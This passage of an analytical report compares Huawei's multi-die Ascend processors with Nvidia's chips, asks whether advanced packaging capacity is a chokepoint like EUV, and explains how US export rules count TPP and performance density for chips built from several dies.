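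The design works by shortening the path to memory. Hybrid bonding can connect a memory die to the logic across its whole face, whereas HBM connects only along the edges of the processor. TrendForce (2025) calls this near-memory computing. It saves time and energy whenever most of a processor's work is fetching data, but it doesn't reduce the energy a 14 nm transistor needs to switch.

3DTested's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* gives the design's speed as 120 trillion operations a second. If that is a 16-bit figure, it is about an eighth of the H100's, so the design could rival a 4 nm chip only for certain work. The H100 can read the 70-billion-parameter language model discussed earlier from memory 48 times a second, producing one token per user each time. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so the 14 nm design has enough computing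 speed for about 860 tokens a second. The H100 would need about 18 users sharing each reading to produce as many. With fewer users, the 14 nm design could equal or beat the H100 if its memory were fast enough, but with hundreds of users, the H100 could produce several times as many tokens.

The design would thus suit quick answers for a few users at a time, but not training or long prompts, where arithmetic is usually the limit. Capacity is also a difficulty. One layer of 18 nm memory covering an 800-square-millimetre die would hold under 20 gigabytes, so this 70-gigabyte model would need at least four layers or several packages. The memory would also sit directly against the hot logic.

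Wei named no product and reported no measurements in the speech. DIGITIMES's headline, *China's new 3D hybrid-bonded AI chip rivals Nvidia's 4nm class*, implied that the chip existed, but Tom's Hardware called the design hypothetical in *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* and reported seeing no evidence for it.

The closest example with published results is a Huawei phone chip that stacks logic on logic. Huawei reports that this raised the chip's transistor density by 54 per cent and cut its power by 41 per cent, but it does not plan to use the method in an Ascend AI chip until 2030, according to Epoch AI. A phone chip is much easier to stack than an AI chip because it is small and draws perhaps 10 watts. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 per cent of phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks will. At the same defect rate, only about 1 per cent of stacks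 made from 800-square-millimetre dies would work, unless the manufacturer could test the dies before bonding them.

### How many older dies equal one leading processor?

The B200 is a reasonable chip to compare against, because Huawei expects to come close to it in 2028. The B200 does 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Matching that takes 4.5 Ascend 950s at full rated speed, or nine compute dies with a total area of 3,600 square millimetres. The B200's two dies cover about 1,600 square millimetres.

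The number of wafers needed depends on yield. Epoch AI's example for SMIC, a 70 per cent yield on a phone die of 137 square millimetres, implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, 35 per cent of the 950's dies would be free of defects. A wafer holds about 143 of them, so about 50 would be good, and nine dies would take 0.18 of a wafer. If Nvidia's rate is 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45 per cent of the roughly 60 dies on a wafer would work, and the B200's two would take 0.07 of a wafer. Both manufacturers can use more of their dies by switching off faulty cores.

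The best estimate of power use comes from the Atlas 350 card. Its 8-bit rate should be half its 4-bit rate, or 780 trillion operations a second at 600 watts. Matching a B200 would take 5.8 cards and about 3,500 watts, although the card's power figure may include some parts that Nvidia's does not.

| | To equal one B200 | To equal one Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 processors | 4.5 | 17.5 |
| Compute dies | 9, against 2 | 35, against 2 |
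| Compute silicon | 3,600 mm², against 1,600 | 14,000 mm², against 1,600 |
| Wafers | 0.18, against 0.07 | 0.70, against 0.07 |
| Power | 3,500 W, against 1,000 | 13,500 W, against 1,800 |

A nine-die package is conceivable. With eight memory stacks, it would cover about 4,500 square millimetres, close to the largest package that Epoch AI lists for TSMC in 2026, which is 5.5 times the print limit. The plant would have to attach 17 pieces of silicon without a fatal error. If each attachment succeeds 99 per cent of the time, 84 per cent of packages work, but at 95 per cent only 42 per cent do. A 35-die package is out of reach, because its compute dies alone would cover 16 times the print limit and TSMC plans to reach only 14 times in 2028.

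These figures compare Huawei's designs with Nvidia's, and the node explains only part of the difference. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's N3P process fits 224 million transistors per square millimetre and SMIC's N+3 fits 113 million. At SMIC's density, Rubin's 336 billion transistors would need about 3,000 square millimetres, or eight dies the size of the 950's. The other 27 dies are needed because Rubin's better arithmetic units and faster operation let it do far more 8-bit arithmetic per transistor. Huawei could copy some of that without EUV, which is the best technical reason to expect the gap to narrow. A 14 nm process is much less promising because it fits only about 30 million transistors per square millimetre, so Rubin's circuits would cover about 11,000 square millimetres.

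### Whole systems

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of the 910C processors in 16 racks. Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 Blackwell processors in one rack.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit operations per second | 300,000 trillion | 180,000 trillion |
| Memory | 49 TB | 13 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | 575 TB/s |
| One-way link per processor | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
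| Compute silicon | 510,000 mm² | 115,000 mm² |
| Power (analysts' estimates) | about 560 kW | about 145 kW |

Huawei's CloudMatrix does 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's rack with 4.4 times the silicon and 3.9 times the power, so it uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation. Huawei would need about 230 processors and 335 kilowatts to match the rack's arithmetic. The CloudMatrix uses only 1.8 times as much energy per unit of memory bandwidth, so it is more competitive on work limited by memory bandwidth.

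Advanced packaging joins the two dies and the memory within each 910C, but the system's scale comes from its network, which uses a lot of power. For the upcoming Ascend 960 system, Huawei has moved the optical parts close to the processors. This replaces 48,000 optical modules with 5,500 units and saves more than 550 kilowatts, according to 董. That is about 134 watts for each of the system's 4,096 processors.

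The successor to the CloudMatrix does worse against Nvidia's current rack. Xu promised a system of 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets, with 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin rack. But the machine Huawei showed in July 2026 had 1,024 processors and did a million trillion 8-bit operations a second, 董 reports. One Rubin rack, with 72 processors, does 1.26 million trillion. If the 950DT draws as much power as the 950PR card, the processors in Huawei's machine use over 600 kilowatts, compared with about 130 kilowatts for those in Nvidia's.

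Larger systems also have trouble keeping every processor busy. The CloudMatrix 384 has enough network capacity for all its processors to communicate at full speed at once, but Epoch AI explains that the 8,192-processor design does not, so distant processors share links and may wait for data. The larger design should suit models made of many small "experts", because engineers can spread the experts over many processors and the messages between them are short. On other work, it may run far below its peak speed.

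Software can recover some of this loss. Huawei says its clusters of 100,000 processors now use 35 per cent of their peak computing capacity for useful work, up from 20 per cent (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！*). That increase has the same effect as adding 75 per cent more processors at the old rate. But Epoch AI reports that when the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend processors, Huawei's own engineers could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

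### Three meanings of "matching"

Packaging older dies together can match the peak performance of a leading chip, provided the leading chip doesn't improve. Nine of today's SMIC dies in one package would match a B200, and better circuit design would reduce that number. But Nvidia can package better dies the same way, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

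Performance per watt depends much more on the node. At 8 bits, the Atlas 350 uses about 0.77 picojoules per operation, compared with 0.35 for the H100, 0.22 for the B200 and 0.10 for Rubin. Huawei could add dies and run them all at a lower voltage, but to match the B200 it would have to cut the voltage by almost half, which is too low for many transistors to work reliably. Bonding memory closer to the processor can save more when most of the energy goes to moving data, which is the sound part of Wei's argument.

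A country's total output is limited by its supply of good dies and of memory to go with them. Packaging helps by making small dies usable. With 0.26 defects per square centimetre, a wafer supplies about 6,500 square millimetres of working silicon if it is cut into 800-square-millimetre dies, and about 20,000 if it is cut into 400-square-millimetre dies. Switching off faulty cores narrows that difference, but the gain is still large. Putting more of those small dies in each package doesn't add to the total, because four dies do roughly the same arithmetic in one package as in two. It also means that a failed assembly wastes more dies.

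Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million processors. Measured in H100s, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total. The model's inputs are uncertain and include a guess at smuggled memory, but even the case most favourable to Huawei gives it 6 per cent. Epoch's estimate of 800,000 Ascends for 2025 is close to the 812,000 that the market researcher IDC counted, according to 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026).

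### Cheap electricity or scarce silicon?

The extra power that older dies use may matter little in China, where electricity is cheap and plentiful. Matching a B200 with Ascends takes about 2,500 extra watts, which costs around $1,300 a year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The Ascends themselves would cost about $90,000 at Epoch AI's assumed price. National supply does not look like an obvious obstacle either. Matching Nvidia's entire 2026 output would take about 45 million Ascend 950s, which would draw 27 gigawatts before cooling and networks. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 alone, much of it solar.

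The other reading is that silicon is scarce, so every extra die in a package leaves fewer for other processors. Those 45 million Ascends would need about 150,000 wafers a month at the yield assumed above. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC will be able to make 60,000 a month in 2026 on all its processes of 7 nm and below, and phone chips need some of those. Even with unlimited electricity and memory, China could not make enough dies for that many Ascends.

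At present volumes, though, Epoch AI considers HBM a tighter limit than wafers. The 950 chips it expects in 2026 would need fewer than 5,000 wafers a month, and SemiAnalysis also forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck. But the 950's small dies suggest that good N+3 silicon is harder to get than SMIC's total capacity implies, since a company short only of memory would want as much computing silicon as possible beside each HBM stack.

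Huawei's recent decisions also suggest that supply is short. 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？* (2026) reports that Huawei has cut its planned Ascend 960 system from 15,488 processors to 4,096, and that Xu has admitted production can't meet demand even within China. The article quotes experts who blame shortages of manufacturing capacity and HBM, though the new optical design may be another reason for the smaller system.

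The evidence suggests that scarcity is the main limit on China's total output, and cheap electricity does not remove it. The balance could change as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's domestic supply in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Huawei would then gain more from putting extra compute dies beside each memory stack, but it would need many more wafers from SMIC to do so.

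## Who controls packaging capacity, and is it a chokepoint?

Nvidia and AMD can buy better dies and more memory than Huawei can, but they have had to queue for packaging. *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that packaging has at times limited Nvidia's shipments more than wafer supply has. This raises the question of whether packaging is a chokepoint like EUV lithography, a step at which a few governments could decide who gets AI chips.

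Packaging capacity is a chokepoint only if it has few suppliers, has no close substitute, and would take a long time to replicate, and if governments have power over the suppliers. A queue for capacity isn't enough to make it one.

EUV comes close to passing all four. ASML has had no competitor since the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon gave up on the technology, and DUV machines become a worse substitute with each node. Money did little to speed up development. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung promised ASML €1.38 billion for research, much of it on EUV, but the first foundry chips made with EUV went on sale only around 2018. The Dutch government has also shown that it can keep the machines out of China.

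### Who packages AI processors

TSMC is by far the largest supplier. The main companies don't publish their market shares for this kind of packaging, but their revenue gives a rough idea. In January 2026 TSMC expected advanced packaging to bring in slightly more than a tenth of its revenue for the year, which would now be about $17 billion. ASE, the largest OSAT, forecast about $3.2 billion from its most advanced packaging and testing. The five-to-one ratio is only approximate, because TSMC's figure includes packages for phones and ASE's includes testing.

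ASE and Amkor lead the packaging industry, but most of their work is ordinary packaging for phones, cars and household electronics. Market shares for the whole industry are therefore a misleading guide to who controls packaging for AI chips.

The other suppliers do different parts of the work:

- ASE and its subsidiary SPIL, both Taiwanese, have long done the last stage of CoWoS for TSMC, attaching the finished interposer to its substrate. They are now adding lines for the whole process.
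- Amkor has its headquarters in Arizona but does most of its advanced work in South Korea.
- Intel sells EMIB to outside customers. It is offering the newer EMIB-T for custom AI chips from companies such as Google and Amazon, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese news report.
- Samsung is the only company that makes advanced logic and HBM and can also package them together. It has had few large AI customers for the combination.

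There are also few buyers. In mid-2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would use about 60 per cent of the CoWoS wafers processed in 2026, Broadcom 15 per cent and AMD 11 per cent. The bank now expects AMD's share to rise and Nvidia's to fall in 2027, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026). Supply-chain sources cited in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) say that Nvidia and Apple still dominate TSMC's advanced wafer and packaging capacity taken together. Apple matters more for the wafers than for the packaging.

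Judged by its number of suppliers, packaging is a fairly good chokepoint. One company does most of the work and perhaps four others can do some of it, whereas EUV has only one supplier.

### Can a customer go elsewhere?

In July 2026, an analyst asked TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, about Intel's EMIB-T packaging (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Wei replied that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" and that he welcomed the alternative. If Intel packages more chips, TSMC can sell more wafers, which are most of its business.

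This attitude is unusual for a company that controls a chokepoint. ASML, for example, has no reason to want a second maker of EUV machines, because it makes its money selling them. But TSMC treats packaging partly as a service that helps sell wafers, so it gains when a rival relieves the shortage. C.C. Wei also called packaging and wafer manufacturing "two different things", and pointed out that if they weren't, ASE would already be competing with TSMC in wafers.

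TSMC's chief executive was less generous about his rivals' abilities in October. He said TSMC was producing packages five times the print limit in volume and that he did not think any other company could, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese report of the next earnings call. TSMC is developing versions of nine and 14 times the limit. The chief executive is not a neutral judge, and Intel's published plans for EMIB-T included packages of more than eight times the limit in 2026. But those plans don't show that Intel can make such packages in volume, and his claim is plausible for the largest packages. It would be wrong for smaller ones, since ASE, Amkor, Samsung and Intel have all sold packages that combine logic with HBM.

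Even when a rival has a suitable process, a customer can't simply move a finished product to it. Dies designed for a silicon interposer usually have their finest bumps in different places from dies designed for EMIB, so the designer has to lay out the connections again and recheck how the package carries power, sheds heat and bends as it warms. The packaging company then builds samples for qualification, and the customer heats, cools and runs them for months to see whether they fail. The change can easily take a year or more.

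An alternative supplier is thus a much better substitute for a chip designer's next product than for its current one. If a government ordered TSMC to stop packaging a certain processor, the designer would lose most of that generation's sales, but it could plan the next generation around another supplier from the start.

Experience matters too, because few newcomers could match the yield in the DIGITIMES headline *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). For a package with two compute dies and eight memory stacks, a 98 per cent yield requires each of the ten attachments to succeed about 99.8 per cent of the time. A less experienced company with a 99 per cent success rate per attachment would lose nearly one package in ten, compared with TSMC's one in 50.

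But the high yield also counts against calling packaging a chokepoint, because it means TSMC has a mature process that it can copy from one building to another without much trial and error.

### How fast capacity is growing

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. The usual figures come from equipment suppliers and brokers, so the numbers in the table are all supply-chain estimates.

| | CoWoS wafers a month (estimates) | Change |
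|---|---|---|
| 2024 | just over 30,000 | – |
| 2025 | 70,000 | about 2.3 times |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | 1.5 times |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 1.3 times |

The figures up to 2027 come from 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a repost of a DIGITIMES report, and the last comes from AsiaAI.FYI. Some people in the industry expect 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027, a year sooner. The broker Mizuho raised its 2026 figure from 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！* (2026). Many reports repeat the 130,000 figure, but they may all rely on the same few equipment makers, so the repetition adds little confidence.

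Even if the estimates are off by a fifth, capacity has grown at least threefold in two years. TSMC beat its own target, which was 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026. ASML, by comparison, delivered 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, an increase of 9 per cent. The number of packages is growing more slowly than the number of wafers, because each package now takes up more of a wafer, but it is still growing much faster than EUV deliveries.

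Packaging can grow this fast because its tools are simpler and come from more suppliers. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) puts the tools' lead time at seven to nine months or more. In October, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, from Tom's Hardware, put it at eight months. Equipment makers were nervous in July because TSMC had not yet divided up its 2027 orders, and they feared a price war and late deliveries. TSMC's chief financial officer, who has more information than the equipment makers but also more reason to sound confident, told investors the same month that he foresaw no bottleneck in the company's expansion.

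Packaging lines are also cheap by the standards of chipmaking. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026. Between 10 and 20 per cent of that, or about $6 billion to $13 billion, will go to packaging, testing, masks and a few other things, while 70 to 80 per cent, or at least $42 billion, will go to advanced wafer production.

This evidence shows that TSMC can quickly copy what it already does, but it is weaker evidence of how long a newcomer would need. C.C. Wei told investors that choosing a new chip technology and bringing it to volume takes about five years, but he was discussing wafers, and he benefits if customers believe that leaving TSMC is slow. The established OSATs are a better guide. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) describes TSMC's packaging partners as adding capacity alongside it.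 Amkor is tripling its planned investment in Gwangju, South Korea, to 3 trillion won (about $2 billion) between 2026 and 2031, according to EconoTimes' *Amkor Triples Investment in Gwangju Chip Packaging to 3 Trillion Won* (2026). Evertiq's *Amkor breaks ground on new building in South Korea* (2026) notes that the site has been part of Amkor's Korean operations since the 1990s, so the company is extending a plant with trained staff, which is much easier than starting one.

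An experienced company can therefore replicate advanced packaging capacity within perhaps two or three years of deciding to build, while ASML and its backers took two decades to develop EUV lithography.

### Memory and other narrow inputs

A packaging plant depends on parts and materials from other companies, and some of these inputs have fewer suppliers than packaging itself does. The shares below are industry estimates, mostly from 2025.

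| Input | What it does | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, with practically the whole market |
| Substrate | Connects the package to the circuit board | Ibiden and Shinko (Japan), Unimicron (Taiwan), AT&S (Austria) and others |
| Insulating film | Separates the substrate's layers of wiring | Ajinomoto (Japan), with more than nine-tenths |
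| Low-expansion glass cloth | Stops the substrate from warping when hot | Nittobo (Japan), with a large majority |
| Bonding machines | Place and join dies | Hanmi (South Korea), ASMPT (Singapore), Besi (Netherlands) |

HBM is the most important of these. A processor designed for HBM has no good substitute for it. The market researcher Counterpoint estimated that SK Hynix had 62 per cent of HBM shipments in the second quarter of 2025, Micron 21 per cent and Samsung 17 per cent, though analysts expected Samsung to recover some of its share in 2026.

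Samsung has led the wider memory market for most of the past three decades, so its low share of HBM shows how hard HBM is to make. It announced a twelve-layer version of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, in February 2024, but the press did not report that the product had passed Nvidia's tests until September 2025. If one of the three existing makers needed some 19 months to satisfy its most important customer, a newcomer would need much longer, because it would first have to master ordinary memory at an advanced node. Several Chinese companies are trying to do that.

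Memory makers' current high margins are weak evidence of a chokepoint, because memory prices depend on demand even when the number of suppliers hardly changes. In July, C.C. Wei joked that he was jealous of their 86 per cent gross margins, when TSMC's own was 67.7 per cent. But in 2023, when the same three companies dominated memory, a glut pushed all of them into losses on it.

Ajinomoto, a food company that developed its film from the chemistry of seasonings, has a market share much like ASML's, but the film would be a poor point of control. Manufacturers use it in nearly every high-performance processor, including those in laptops and game consoles, so cutting off supply would affect far more than AI. It is also easy to divert because it is light and comes in rolls. Glass cloth has similar drawbacks, and Nittobo's rivals have begun to expand because the shortage has raised prices. A sole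 supplier is useful to regulators only if they can restrict AI chips without restricting other products and can track where the goods go.

Bonding machines are easier to count. Several companies make them and customers often have a choice, which is what matters for capacity. Whether governments should control the machines is a separate question. Even test equipment can hold up production. C.C. Wei of TSMC told investors that some customers' products needed so much testing that the company had to shift money from other areas to buy more testers.

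### Why Arizona still depends on Taiwan

In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made at TSMC's plant in Arizona. The dies could not be packaged into processors there, because the United States had no CoWoS plant. TSMC has been sending such wafers to Taiwan for packaging, and many of the finished processors then go back across the Pacific in servers.

The United States will probably be able to make more advanced wafers before it can package them. TSMC has brought forward volume production at its second Arizona fab, a 3 nm plant, to the third quarter of 2027, according to 华尔街见闻. Its packaging plans are vaguer. In January 2026 it was applying for permits for its first Arizona packaging plant. In July it added $100 billion to its investment in the state, bringing the total to $265 billion. The new money is for both wafer and packaging fabs. C.C. Wei thought it would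 pay for four or more such fabs, but said he had no firm schedule. He has since sent a team to assess Texas.

Amkor has a clearer timetable. When it broke ground in Arizona in October 2025, it expected to finish the first building in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. In September 2026, Amkor announced a second phase because customers had already committed to more work than the first phase could handle.

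| Amkor's Arizona campus | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanroom area | 33,000 m² | 60,000 m² |
| Construction | began October 2025 | to begin late 2027 |
| Completion | planned for mid-2027 | planned for the end of 2029 |

The two phases will cost about $12 billion, up from the $7 billion Amkor had planned a year earlier. Amkor's customers are helping to pay. TSMC and Amkor (2026) announced in June that TSMC will buy packaging and testing from Amkor in Arizona under a ten-year agreement, and in July Nvidia agreed to the $1.5 billion prepayment that Stanciuc describes. Three chipmakers gave ASML a similar sum in 2012 to develop new technology, whereas Nvidia is paying for more capacity in a technology that already works.

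Taiwan's own capacity is also growing. TSMC is building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs there over the next several years, and only five or six elsewhere. So Taiwan's share of the world's packaging may fall by 2030, but it will still be more than half.

A blockade of Taiwan or a war there would stop most production of AI processors within weeks. TSMC's CoWoS lines are in Taiwan, and so is much of the advanced capacity of ASE and SPIL, so the nearest alternatives would fail too. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon would all lose supply. Nvidia alone would lose almost half a million processors a month, going by Epoch AI's estimate of its output. HBM made in Korea would pile up because there would be few places to send it, and Micron would lose some of its HBM supply because it makes part of it in Taiwan. AI companies could keep using the processors they already had, but would struggle to add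 more or replace those that failed.

Packaging is only part of that risk. The same crisis would also stop production of most of the world's 3 nm and 2 nm wafers, leaving spare packaging lines in other countries with little to package. Packaging would be the main bottleneck mostly for wafers made in Arizona. If a crisis came before Amkor's plant was running, those wafers would have to go to Amkor in South Korea, to Samsung or to Intel's plants in New Mexico and Malaysia. Unless Nvidia had already qualified its processors there, it would have to wait many months.

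### A shortage or a chokepoint?

People in the industry call packaging a bottleneck because demand exceeds supply, but it is a chokepoint only if a buyer who is refused can't go elsewhere. If demand for AI chips fell by half, TSMC would have idle packaging lines, ASE and Amkor would cut their prices, and a customer that TSMC turned away would have several eager alternatives. ASML would sell fewer machines, but it would still be the only company selling them.

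By that standard, most of the evidence on packaging points to a shortage. Capacity roughly doubles each year, and customers can speed up the expansion by prepaying. The reported CoWoS price rise of up to 20 per cent, which TSMC has not confirmed, would be a normal response to full production lines. The size of the shortage is uncertain. C.C. Wei told investors that he believes each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because their combined orders exceed what the market can absorb. TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centres to avoid building capacity that won't be needed.

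Chen reports that TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm wafers were also in short supply in September. C.C. Wei called that shortage "very big" in July and expects demand to stay strong until 2029 or 2030. When wafers, memory and packaging are all scarce, adding capacity for one still leaves output limited by the others.

A shortage can still help a government that wants to restrict sales. While every good packaging line is full, Intel, ASE and Amkor have little room for a buyer refused by TSMC. Compliance also costs packaging companies little, since they can sell a refused customer's place to another buyer the same day. Both advantages disappear when supply catches up with demand, and packaging companies would then have the most reason to lobby against the rules. A policy designed in 2026 around scarce packaging might therefore work well for two or three years and then weaken, even if the law stayed the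 same.

The case for calling packaging a chokepoint is strongest for the largest packages, where TSMC may have no equal yet, and for products already in production, which designers can't quickly move to another supplier. The need for HBM strengthens the case, because HBM meets the criteria for a chokepoint (few suppliers, few substitutes and difficult replication) much better than assembly does.

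Packaging outside China easily passes the last test, the reach of governments. The companies are based in the United States, or in Taiwan and South Korea, which work with Washington on export controls or depend on it for security. Their memory, film and tools come mostly from the same countries and from Japan and Europe. But restricting packaging would take several agreements, whereas restricting EUV took only one, with the Netherlands. Some would have to be with countries such as Malaysia that host plants and have fewer reasons to cooperate. New plants in Arizona would put more of the work directly under American law. These governments can reach Chinese packaging companies only through the machines, materials and memory those companies still buy from abroad.

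## How do US rules count a chip built from several dies and memory stacks?

The limits in 3A090 apply to the finished chip. The control list treats two or more dies bonded to a common base as one integrated circuit, so BIS adds up the performance of all the dies in a package. A designer who joins two 7 nm dies to match one 4 nm die therefore gains no advantage under 3A090. But BIS has changed its measures several times since 2022, and some suit multi-die chips better than others.

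### The transfer-rate test of 2022

The first version of 3A090, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in October 2022, covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations and summed over all its processing units, had to reach 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange data with non-memory chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions.

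Training a large model takes thousands of processors that constantly exchange results, so slow links make a processor less useful for training. Nvidia's A100 only just met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of 600 GB/s. Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same arithmetic performance but links of 400 GB/s, and later slowed the H100's links to make the H800. Neither version needed a licence. The slower links hindered training only slightly, because engineers can arrange the work so that less data passes between processors. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

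Within a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) concluded that some chips outside the entry offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and it rewrote the test. BIS told one commenter that it had kept the transfer rate, but the revised entry does not contain one, and only a lower-level entry, 3A991, still does.

Advanced packaging would have weakened the 2022 test anyway. When a designer puts two dies in one package, the busiest traffic stays inside the package. The 2022 text was unclear about whether a link between the dies counted as an input or output. If such links did not count, Nvidia could have sold the B200 freely by cutting its external links to 599 GB/s, even though the B200 scores 36,000, 7.5 times the arithmetic threshold.

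### TPP and performance density

Since October 2023, BIS has scored chips by TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of certain dies in square millimetres. A data-centre chip falls under 3A090.a or 3A090.b if it meets both conditions in any row of this table.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
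| 3A090.b | at least 2,400 but below 4,800 | at least 1.6 but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | at least 3.2 but below 5.92 |

Paragraph .a covers the most powerful chips. BIS described those in .b as less powerful but still good enough for a well-funded buyer to train large models. The 2023 rule let exporters send .b chips to China if they notified BIS and the government did not object within 25 days.

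BIS also changed how exporters determine the bit length of an operation. The 2022 text used the bit length of the longest input or output, so an 8-bit multiplication whose result was added to a 32-bit total could count as a 32-bit operation. The new formula uses only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security added performance density because it worried about buyers "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would equal a restricted one. Suppose a manufacturer splits a design with a TPP of 8,000 into two chips of 4,000. Each chip is below the 4,800 threshold, but it has half the area, so its performance density is unchanged. On the processes that Nvidia and AMD use, that density would be far above the 5.92 threshold.

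Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for China after the 2023 rule, shows how the calculation works. It uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, with most of the arithmetic disabled, and does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The H20 therefore falls outside every row of the table. Its TPP is just under 2,400, and its density is below the 3.2 that would put it in 3A090.b, compared with 19.4 for the H100. Nvidia had to give up 85 per cent of the die's arithmetic performance to stay outside the entry, but still paid for the whole die.

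### Four small dies in one package

A single die with a TPP of 1,200 is outside 3A090 whatever its performance density, because the lowest TPP in the table is 1,600. Four of these dies in one package have a TPP of 4 × 1,200 = 4,800, so the package falls under 3A090.a. With two or three dies, the outcome depends on how large they are.

| Dies in the package | TPP | Dies of 62 mm² (density 19.4) | Dies of 400 mm² (density 3) | Dies of 800 mm² (density 1.5) |
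|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | outside | outside | outside |
| 2 | 2,400 | 3A090.a | 3A090.b | outside |
| 3 | 3,600 | 3A090.a | 3A090.b | outside |
| 4 | 4,800 | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

The 62-square-millimetre die has the same density as the H100, and two of them are enough to put a package in the strictest category. Joining identical dies never changes the density, because performance and area grow in proportion.

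The same four dies stay outside 3A090 if they sit in four separate packages on one circuit board, because BIS applies the entry to individual chips. A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain at least one listed chip. However many unlisted chips a computer has, they don't bring it under 4A090, though another control, such as the one on supercomputers, may apply. This gives exporters a reason to avoid advanced packaging. The rule still limits the buyer, who gets the same arithmetic capacity but has to move data between the dies over slower links that use more energy.

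The rules leave a larger gap for bare dies. BIS judges chips on a wafer by the same thresholds as finished ones, so an exporter could send four loose dies with a TPP of 1,200 each to a Chinese packaging plant as unlisted goods, and the plant could join them into a listed chip. A single B200 die has a TPP of about 18,000, so it could not be exported as unlisted goods. BIS narrowed this gap in January 2025, partly with a test based on transistor count.

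### Which silicon counts towards the area

When BIS calculates performance density, it counts only the area of logic dies made with non-planar transistors. In these transistors, the channel that carries the current stands up as a fin or runs through the gate, instead of lying flat at the surface of the silicon. Most manufacturers adopted them at about 16 nm. If BIS counted the area of every die, a designer could lower the density of a powerful chip by adding a large, cheap die from an old process.

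Under guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the whole of a logic die counts, even the parts that hold fast on-chip memory, according to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024). In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the bureau tells exporters to leave out HBM, because it is memory and not logic, and to count every level when logic dies are stacked. The base dies of a stacked processor such as AMD's therefore count as well as its compute dies.

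A package with a TPP of 3,600 and 600 square millimetres of 5 nm compute dies has a performance density of 6.0, so it falls under 3A090.a. If the designer adds a 600-square-millimetre input-output die made on a planar 28 nm process, BIS ignores the extra area and the density stays at 6.0. If that die is instead made on a non-planar 12 nm process, its full area counts, so the density drops to 3.0 and the chip moves to 3A090.b.

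BIS counts a square millimetre of 12 nm silicon the same as one of 3 nm silicon, although the 12 nm silicon costs far less. A chip with a TPP of 2,300 on 120 square millimetres of advanced silicon has a density of about 19. Adding 600 square millimetres of 12 nm silicon would lower the density to just below 3.2 and take the chip outside 3A090 altogether. At roughly $4,000 a wafer, that silicon would cost about $50. BIS might refuse to count a die that does no useful work, but a designer could fill it with cache or input-output circuits. The designer would gain little, because the TPP would still have to stay below 2,400, about 15 per cent of the H100's.

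Planar dies that do arithmetic raise a chip's performance density, because their operations add to the TPP while their area does not count. A chip made entirely of planar dies would have no countable area and therefore no defined density, so only the TPP limit of 4,800 could apply to it. China's 14 nm process is non-planar, so the 14 nm chip that Wei Shaojun proposed would have a defined density. But the thresholds would have no practical effect if a Chinese company designed, made and packaged the chip in China and did not export it.

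### Memory before and after packaging

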